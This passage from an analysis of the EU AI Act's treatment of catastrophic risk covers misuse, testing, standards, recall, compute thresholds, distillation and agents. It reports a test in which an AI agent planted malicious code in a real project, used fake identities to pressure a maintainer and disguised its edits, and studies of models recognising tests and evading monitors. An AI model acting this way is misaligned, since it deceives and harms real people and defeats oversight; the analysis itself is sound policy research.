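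The list must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. On many presses, for example, the operator must hold down two buttons, which keeps both hands away from the die. An operator in a hurry may tape one button down. The manufacturer can foresee this and fit a control that requires both buttons to be pressed at almost the same moment for every stroke. This largely solves the problem because the operator does not want to be injured.

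Someone who wants to grow a pathogen will try to get around a safeguard. If the model refuses a question, they can rephrase it, split it into innocent-looking parts or try another model. The likelihood of misuse therefore depends on how determined and inventive a few people are, and is hard to predict from past behaviour. A single success could also cause more harm than all the industrial-press accidents in Europe combined.

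Developers foresee this misuse, since the Code names biological weapons as a risk they must examine. But the legal concept of foreseeable misuse was designed for haste, habit and carelessness. Product-safety law usually leaves malicious use to the police, and the maker of a kitchen knife does not have to make it unusable as a weapon. The EU has used a different kind of law for ordinary products that are useful to terrorists. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on explosives precursors limits which chemicals the public can buy and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions.

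Frontier models have no narrow purpose. Before the Code existed, Pouget and Zuhdi doubted that developers could turn general worries about such models into verifiable practice without concrete scenarios. The Act's general-purpose chapter has since addressed much of this objection, because systemic risk does not depend on an intended purpose and the Code requires developers to write the scenarios. The criticism that the Act assumes an intended purpose therefore applies to its high-risk tier rather than its general-purpose chapter.

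Khutsishvili (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities and so overlooks the settings and institutions that determine whether harm occurs. This is a fair criticism of the Act's definition, but it applies less to the Code, which requires developers to trace how a capability would lead to harm.

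Even a clear purpose offers little protection against loss of control, because a model can cause harm while pursuing exactly the task someone set it, as one did in a British test in July 2026.

### What the tests reveal

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, asking AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these runs, out of its 43 attempts, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

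In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

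AISI ran the tests under permissive conditions, with internet access switched on, the developers' cyber safeguards switched off and no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the public cannot use the models in this configuration.

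AISI was measuring hacking skill and had not expected behaviour this severe, which is more troubling for the law's reliance on tests. It discovered the attack because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported replaying the attack in simulation. They stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary of its work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let it continue. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even after 16, it continued the attack in every sample, so an examiner who relied on questioning the model would have been wrongly reassured. When the researchers added a section with the words "DO NOT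 ATTACK", it mostly stopped, but still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 showed a form of "motivated reasoning". It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. Its evidence included a project file meant for AI coding assistants, which a human programmer could equally well have put there. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue.

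They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target and, when it did not, the main reason for stopping that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
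| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zero scores mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might well have gone ahead.

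Anthropic's newer models seem much safer than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model keeps to what people intend) much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had only recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

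This evidence comes only from cybersecurity challenges and relies heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. But it does show a difficulty that inspectors of industrial presses don't face, since a press's light curtain works no better when an inspector is present. Volkswagen's diesel cars did emit less pollution during tests, as investigators revealed in 2015. But engineers had written the software that detected the tests, and other engineers could find and remove it, whereas nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to recognise a test.

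Tests work better for weapons misuse than for loss of control. In an uplift study, testers can measure a model's capability without predicting how it would behave, although the model might still hide what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of whether a model will misbehave "still nascent" and a much harder scientific problem than tests of capability.

Defenders of the product-safety approach can reply that medicines and medical devices carry uncertain hazards too. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without agreeing on how it works, and regulators accept this because trials have shown what it does to patients at a given dose. Regulators can also assess some AI products. Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based medical devices that carried a CE mark in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, although no standard covered AI in such devices. Most had a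 narrow use and well-defined training data, so regulators could still judge them.

The reply shows that product-safety law does not need certainty. But drug trials are informative because a drug acts the same way inside a trial as outside it, and because researchers can stop after a few patients fall ill. A model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, and a single release of a pathogen could cause an epidemic before anyone could intervene.

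A second, stronger reply is that monitoring continues after sale, so tests do not have to find everything. Monitoring caught the attack in AISI's test. Uuk reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Near misses like these can give warning before a catastrophe, as they do with machinery. However, Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic found one of its own monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

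### What a standard can describe

The rule for placing a light curtain on a press shows why standards work for machines. ISO 13855, which sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the die, assumes that a hand moves towards the die at up to 2 metres per second. The manufacturer multiplies that speed by the time the press takes to stop, then adds a small allowance for how far a finger can pass through the beams before they detect it. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds therefore needs at least 40 centimetres plus the allowance. Any competent inspector who measures the same press will get the same answer.

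A comparable formula for biological weapons might multiply three numbers: how many people seriously try to cause an epidemic each year, what share of them would succeed without AI, and the factor by which the model raises that share. Suppose a study finds that the factor is 1.8, that between 2 and 20 people try each year, and that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of them would succeed without AI. The formula then gives between one epidemic in about 2,800 years and one in about 28. If the law allowed one epidemic in 1,000 years, the same model could pass or fail depending on whose guesses the assessor accepted. These figures are invented, but nobody has reliable ones.

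Khutsishvili points out that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which presupposes that someone can foresee the harm and assign it a probability. For loss of control, there isn't even a formula for calculating the risk, because nobody knows which factors to include.

A threshold could instead limit a test result, such as the uplift itself. EU rules already do something similar for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes Covid-19. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the rules specify how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should run them, and what score is good enough. For frontier models, however, a result depends on how skilfully testers draw out a capability, and small changes to a question can produce a very different answer. An agreed procedure would help, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

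It is unclear who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they believe they lack the expertise and authority. They are unlikely to feel better qualified to choose an acceptable risk of an epidemic. Standards are also slow. Pouget and Zuhdi report that they usually take about three years to write and often more than five to update, by which time developers will have released several generations of models.

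The work on high-risk AI systems has been slow even without these difficulties. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act arrived in October 2026. It is EN 18286:2026, on quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). It covers how a company organises its work, which is easier to standardise than what a safe system does. The other standards were still in development that month. Others had already complained about the delays, and in November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

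For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested a standard by October 2026. It relies on the Code, which avoids a similar delay but leaves open what is safe enough.

### What the maker can take back

If a line of presses has a faulty brake, the manufacturer can trace the machines through its sales records and repair them or take them back. Owners will usually cooperate because they do not want an accident. The manufacturer may fail to find a few presses, but each stays in one place and endangers only the people near it.

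A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw than a press. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable 5, offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release. No manufacturer could recover its presses that fast. However, the order could not remove knowledge that users had already gained from the model.

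Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model, because anyone can download the weights, copy them and run them on their own hardware. The developer can publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the model will keep the dangerous one, whereas owners of recalled machinery usually want the fault fixed. CEPS gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose app Italy banned within 72 hours in early 2025. The model's weights remained free to download, including from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

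CEPS proposes legal duties for platforms that host model files, since most users download models there. These duties would probably deter casual users and slow the spread of a newly published model. They would do much less to stop a determined group, because copies also circulate through mirror sites and file-sharing networks.

The further open models trail closed ones, the longer society has before a dangerous capability can no longer be recalled. In June 2026 CEPS put the gap at six months. It also cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard, a general ranking of models. Such rankings may not reflect the skills that matter most for weapons. If the six-month estimate is roughly right, the safeguards on a closed model still give defenders some time to patch software or stock up on vaccines.

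Withdrawal can also fail for a model with unpublished weights, if it copies itself to computers its developer does not control. No agent did this in AISI's test, or even tried to break out of its isolated environment. But AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the code, to remove what an agent had left there, and other agents had already used some of it.

### What amendment could change

Lawmakers could fix several of these mismatches. They could give independent testers access to a developer's logs and training records, so that less depends on what the company notices about its own model. They could replace developers' separate risk thresholds with a common test and limit, chosen by a public authority that is accountable for them. They could also impose duties on platforms that distribute weights. The reliance on intended purpose needs the least change, because the general-purpose chapter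 has already dropped it.

The remaining mismatches come from the technology, so amending the law would not remove them. Engineers cannot inspect a model as they inspect a brake, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, nobody can give reliable odds of an epidemic, and published weights cannot be recalled. Research may ease the first three problems, but even a law designed from the start for catastrophic risk would face all four today. Such a law could still address these problems differently, for example by requiring someone other than the developer to approve the publication of weights, because nobody can prevent their spread after that.

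## Which models count as posing systemic risk, and which dangerous ones do not?

Article 55's duties bind only the providers of models with systemic risk, so they do not cover providers of dangerous models outside that category. If a model is not "general-purpose" as the Act defines it, none of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies.

### How a model enters the category

A model automatically counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since that is hard to measure, Article 51 adds a presumption based on training compute. According to the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

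The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing time well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate whether a model will pass the threshold before a large training run starts. A provider can contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Article 55 duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. Good safeguards are generally not grounds for contesting the classification, because a model with safeguards still has the same capabilities.

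Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) note in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that, under the Act, challenges to a model's systemic-risk classification are meant to succeed only "exceptionally", while the Commission can more easily add a model to the category. They infer that lawmakers worried more about missing a risky model than about burdening a harmless one.

The Commission adds a model by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that supports enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

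- the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training;
- the size and quality of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
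- the number of registered end-users.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Annex does not specify whether a model must meet all these criteria or how to weigh them. A provider below the threshold therefore cannot easily predict whether the Commission will designate its model. But the same vagueness lets the Commission designate models that no fixed formula would cover, and several of the cases below depend on that discretion.

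### What 10^25 operations means

The threshold is a total of 10^25 operations, although Carey and others describe it as a rate per second. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. With 20,000 chips, the company would reach the same total in half the time.

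Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13), which is just over the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach the threshold with about 4.2 trillion tokens.

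The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative computation, so a provider must add later training, such as fine-tuning, and the computation it used to generate any synthetic training data it has not published. Providers may estimate the total from the model's architecture, as here, or from the hardware and how long it ran. Near the threshold, two estimates made in good faith could fall on different sides.

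### The same capability for less computation

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical framework that puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would soon take far fewer:

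| Years later | Operations needed | Position under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | At the systemic-risk threshold |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | Below it |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | Below it |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | Also below 10^23, the Commission's rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all |

If the sixfold rate has held since the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, a developer could now match a model that only just reached the threshold then, while staying far below both figures. But the rate is an average over many tests, and the compute needed for the skills that matter for weapons may have fallen faster or slower.

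Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

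A frontier model can fit Kaplan's description of "under 10^26" and still exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. One that took 6 × 10^25 operations, for example, is six times over it. The description is a bigger problem for rules that set the threshold at 10^26, as the US government's AI Diffusion Framework did in 2025, because models that fit it fall below that threshold.

The presumption probably still covers most frontier models, because leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than cheaper ones. It is more likely to miss models from trailing companies, which can reproduce the previous year's frontier capabilities with less compute.

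Designation may not fully solve this problem, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models at the time. Suppose the best model of 2026 can coach a novice through growing a pathogen, and two years later a small company trains an equally capable model with 3 × 10^23 operations. The best models have improved by then, so the company can argue that its model does not match them, even though it would help the novice just as much. The definition does not depend on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, which is what matters for catastrophic risk.

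### A protein model that does not use language

Some models that might help with weapons do not use human language. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user enters what is known about a protein, such as part of its amino-acid sequence, its shape or keywords for its function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to screen thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

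In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They call these ratings subjective and did not check them by experiment. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The ESM3 paper is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of an imminent danger.

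Some dangerous models can fall outside the AI Act's systemic-risk category because it covers only general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act leaves open whether many tasks within one science are enough. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should usually count as general-purpose, and the smallest version of ESM3, a protein model, has 1.4 billion.

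The Commission's guidelines are narrower. Their indicative criterion is that a model was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates none of these. The guidelines also give a model of weather patterns or physical systems as an out-of-scope example. A model that works only with biological sequences therefore probably cannot be considered for designation under Annex XIII, even though the annex names biological sequences as something to consider.

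Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing text.
- It could revise its guidelines, which are not binding, to drop or loosen the language requirement.
- Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not.
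- The EU could use other laws, for instance by adding biological models to its list of controlled dual-use exports.

They see designation as the easiest short-term step and would combine it with new guidelines. But revising the guidelines might achieve less than they hope, because their paper seems to overstate the computation used to train the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which anyone can download. They put it at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the guidelines' figure of 10^23. The rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size and the 771 billion tokens they report. The higher number probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through EvolutionaryScale's own filtered service. If so, the downloadable version meets neither the computation figure nor the language requirement, and removing the language requirement would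 not bring it within the guidelines. The Commission could still designate it, because the computation figure is only indicative.

Academic developers may also be exempt, because the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists this exemption among the provisions that companies could exploit while obeying the letter of the law, and compares it to the research exemption from international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. EvolutionaryScale would struggle to claim the exemption for ESM3 because it offers commercial licences for the model. A university that built a similar model might well qualify, although the model would be just as useful to an attacker.

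### Small models made from large ones

Distillation is a way of making a small model almost as good as a large one. Developers train the small model, called the student, on a great many answers from the large one, called the teacher. Meyers and colleagues argue that the student probably inherits risks from the teacher even though training it takes far less computation.

The legal duties for a distilled model depend on who distils it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a student model made by the teacher model's developer counts as part of the same model, so the duties carry over. If another company makes the student, that company counts only its own computation.

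Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. A rival pays for access and has it write a trillion tokens of answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the answers take 10^24 operations. The rival mixes them with ordinary text and trains a student of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes another 7.2 × 10^23. If the rival keeps the answers private, it must count both amounts, about 1.7 × 10^24 in total, but it need not count the 5 × 10^25 used to train the teacher. The student's total is therefore about a sixth of the threshold, and lower still if the rival publishes the answers.

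It is hard to say in general how dangerous such a student model would be. A small model can store fewer facts than a large one, so it may learn coding more readily than rare laboratory knowledge. But a developer interested in one subject could choose training questions about it, and no one could tell the resulting model from a harmless one by counting operations.

People can also modify a large model directly. If the developer in this example published the teacher's weights, someone could train away the model's refusals with 100 million tokens of suitable text, which would take about 3 × 10^20 operations. According to the Commission, people who modify a model become its provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether they used more than a third of the original training computation. Here that would be about 1.7 × 10^25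 operations, more than 50,000 times what the modification takes. The Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards changes the systemic risk, however little computation it took. It should do so, because otherwise the person who made the model more dangerous has no duties under Article 55.

The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large training run as a single model, whatever its name. This stops companies from escaping their duties by renaming models. But the Commission acknowledges that, as a result, the grace period for older models, which lasts until August 2027, can cover a version released today. A company could therefore keep training a model from early 2025 and release a much more capable version in late 2026, before the Article 55 duties apply to it. Outsiders may be unable to tell when this happens, because whether a version counts as the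 same model can depend on unpublished details of its training.

### Agents, and the gap between models and systems

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The Act does not define agents. It treats an agent as an AI system built on a model and places the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider.

A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might seem unremarkable as a chatbot. If a small software firm licenses it, gives it a command line, a cloud account and a memory that lasts for weeks, and runs 2,000 copies at once, the system can attempt long tasks that the chatbot could not, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in other companies' networks. The model's classification stays the same, because the threshold covers only the operations used in training, not those used to run the model afterwards.

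The Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model, so it could in principle designate this one. The duties would then fall on the model's developer, who may know nothing of the 2,000 copies, not on the firm that set them up. The firm's own duties depend on what the agent is used for. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that writes, tests and deploys code mainly has to meet transparency rules, unlike a recruitment agent, but must also comply with EU cybersecurity law if the code ends up in connected products. They also found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

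Carey objects more broadly to this division. A model creates the potential for harm, but it can do harm only once someone builds it into a system. Yet the Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to models. A company that builds a system on a powerful model has few duties unless the system has a high-risk use, and Carey warns that companies could exploit this by putting powerful models into products that the Act treats as low-risk.

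The objection is weaker for models above the threshold. Their providers must assess risks from use as well as development, and the Code requires them to consider what a model could do as an agent. Providers who keep a model on their own servers can watch for dangerous uses and cut off customers. But they lose this control if they publish the weights, and they cannot foresee every tool that someone might attach to the model.

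Carey's objection is very strong for models below the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model, neither its developer nor the firm that turns it into an agent has to assess systemic risk.

The British tests of Claude Mythos 5 suggest that both the model and the system around it matter. The testers' choices about the system, such as allowing internet access, helped make the attack possible, but different models in the same simulated scenarios attacked at very different rates. Regulating only systems would not address that difference between models.

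Meyers and colleagues think the Act gives too little weight to deployers, the companies and people who put an AI system to use. A deployer chooses an agent's goals, permissions and environment, and is often best placed to limit them. A general-purpose agent might also move in and out of high-risk uses, for example by sorting invoices and then job applications. Meyers and colleagues expect regulators to rely heavily on monitoring and incident reports, because many risks will appear only once agents are in use. As with the Code's incident reports, these may come too late to prevent catastrophic harm.

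Carey concedes that extending systemic-risk duties to everyone who builds on a model could burden small companies disproportionately and spread responsibility across so many of them that it becomes hard to maintain.

### Computation as a first filter

Supporters of the threshold see it as a first filter, not a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use training compute to pick out models that may be risky. Passing a threshold would trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, and the results would inform which safeguards are appropriate. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

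Using computation in this way has practical advantages. Computation correlates with capability, at least for language models. A company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test, and outsiders can check the estimate against the hardware the company used. This approach also spares the many small developers far from the frontier.

The EU gives the training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP more weight than Heim and Koessler recommend. A model above it gets the full set of duties at once, before anyone has established that it is dangerous, while a model below it gets none of the systemic-risk duties and its provider need not notify the Commission. Unnecessary duties on a harmless model waste its developer's time and money, but an overlooked dangerous model might contribute to an epidemic. A filter for catastrophic risk should therefore miss very few dangerous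 models, even if it flags many harmless ones.

Other simple measures have worse gaps. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users, which is easier to measure and harder to manipulate. Their think tank, CERRE, received support for the project from members including Amazon and Microsoft, though it states that its research is independent. User numbers suit harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as those from addictive design, but not weapons misuse, where one small group with a capable model is enough. A model that escapes human control might also have no registered users.

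Developers have discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a language model predicts text before its later training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in efficiency that a count of operations does not. But as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

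The number of models above the threshold is growing. Carey put it at about 25 in 2025, all from private companies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. There are far fewer providers, and the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed 5 to 15. All these counts are rough, because they rely partly on outsiders' estimates of computation and because the law may count several commercial releases as one model. If Kaplan is right that the estimates have been too high for Claude, some of the models listed may fall below the threshold.

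The research group Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training computation must either cover a large number of models or have its threshold raised over time. But as training becomes more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with the same capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but no single figure can both limit the number of models covered and keep covering the same capabilities. In April 2026 its guidance still gave 10^25 floating-point operations. The public record does not make clear whether the Commission has changed the threshold since then or has designated any model below it.

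Lawmakers could ease the conflict by separating notification from the full duties, as Heim and Koessler's argument implies. Developers whose models exceed a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, would have to notify the Commission and run a short set of common tests for dangerous capabilities. The heavier duties would depend on the test results instead of the size of the training run. This would cover the distilled student in the example above, and could cover the larger biological models if the tests did not assume that a model uses language. The downloadable ESM3 would probably still be too small, so the Commission would have to designate models like it individually.

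## Which harms count as systemic risk?

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider has to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that it poses. Which dangers these are depends on one sentence in the Act, Article 3(65). In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk:

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
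- can spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies and users that a model passes through after it leaves its developer.

The word "specific" excludes dangers that have little to do with advanced AI, such as a faulty spreadsheet in a hospital pharmacy. It also creates a problem, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models of the day. Once cheap models have the same dangerous capabilities, a frontier developer could argue that the danger is no longer specific to its own model. If that argument succeeded, the law would stop covering the danger just as more people became able to cause it. The Commission could reply that "specific to" means "arising from" and not "found only in". That is the better reading, but the text does not settle the point.

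The condition about the EU market excludes very little. Its wording reflects the Act's legal basis and fits an epidemic awkwardly, but any disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which closed borders and factories across Europe, would meet it. A danger can meet the condition because of the model's reach or because of the harm that would result, so it can qualify even if only one customer ever misuses the model.

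The value-chain condition suits ordinary defects best. If 400 companies build products on one model, a flaw in the model reaches all of their products. On a narrow reading, the condition would not count an attack by someone who uses a chatbot to grow a pathogen as a systemic risk, because the attacker needs only one account and the harm then spreads by infection.

Recital 110 makes that narrow reading hard to defend. Its list of dangers that need attention includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a legal paper, calls the Act's recitals "nonbinding but clarifying". A court could not fine a company for breaching Recital 110, but it would use the recital to interpret Article 3(65).

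Scholars also disagree about whether a model must meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) to be classified as posing such a risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that it must, and that high-impact capabilities alone are not enough. Recital 111 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) supports the simpler view that such capabilities are sufficient.

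### A term borrowed from finance

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will bring down others. Suppose a bank collapses owing €8 billion to a second bank, which has only €5 billion of capital. The second bank fails too and cannot repay a third. Carey cites Kaufman and Scott, who define the term as the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than individual parts of it. Supervisors can look for this danger in advance by finding out which banks owe money to which others.

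The term "systemic risk" had broadened before the AI Act adopted it. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied it to threats to health, transport, telecommunications and the environment. The Digital Services Act later used it for risks from online platforms without defining it.

According to Carey, the AI Act broadened the concept of systemic risk used in finance. Financial systemic risk comes from inside the system, through the links between institutions, but under the Act it can also come from a model's effects on the society around it. The Act does not require one failure to cause another. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city" as only one danger among many. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues list cascading effects among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk but are not essential to one. The list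 also includes speed, irreversibility and "asymmetric impact", where a few people can cause disproportionate harm.

These changes help the Act deal with catastrophe, because a nerve agent attack could kill thousands of people without bringing down any network. The drawback is that, while bank supervisors can quantify cascading failures, the AI Office has no comparable test of whether a danger from AI is systemic.

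The closest AI equivalent to a banking crisis is the simultaneous failure of many products built on the same model. For example, a bad update could disrupt hospital triage, port scheduling and fraud checks on the same morning. Yet such failures are not among the four risks that the Code always requires providers to assess.

### The four risks in the Code

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful |
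| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do |

The definition of loss of control is broad. Because it includes the word "reliably", engineers who can shut a model down nine times out of ten already count as having lost control of it. It sets no minimum number of copies and does not require the model to have harmed anyone yet. Samwald and colleagues list several possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and autonomously creating or improving other AI systems. They also want providers to consider whether a model can tell that someone is evaluating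 it, a possibility that made the British tests hard to interpret.

The definition works less well for a gradual loss of control. Thousands of organisations could hand decisions to AI systems from a dozen developers. Engineers could still switch off any one of these systems, but switching off all of them would stop wages, deliveries and electricity. People would then have lost control of the systems as a group, even though no single model had escaped human control.

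Signatories must also search for risks beyond the four named ones, starting from five broad types, which match the interests in Article 3(65), and a list of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, the welfare of animals and other non-human beings, and the concentration of power. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which started from the Act's definition and surveyed the literature, found 13 broad categories of risk and 50 contributing factors. A provider cannot study all of these as thoroughly as it studies biological weapons, so in practice the four named risks will get most of the attention.

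### Elcano's test

The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, takes a much bleaker view of the Act. Its *Risk without borders* compares the Act with nine kinds of malicious use, which it defines as using AI with intent to cause harm.

| Coverage | Kinds of malicious use |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Biological and chemical weapons; deliberately created rogue AI; autonomous weapons and other military use; concentration of power |
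| Partial | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud and scams; cyberattacks |
| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

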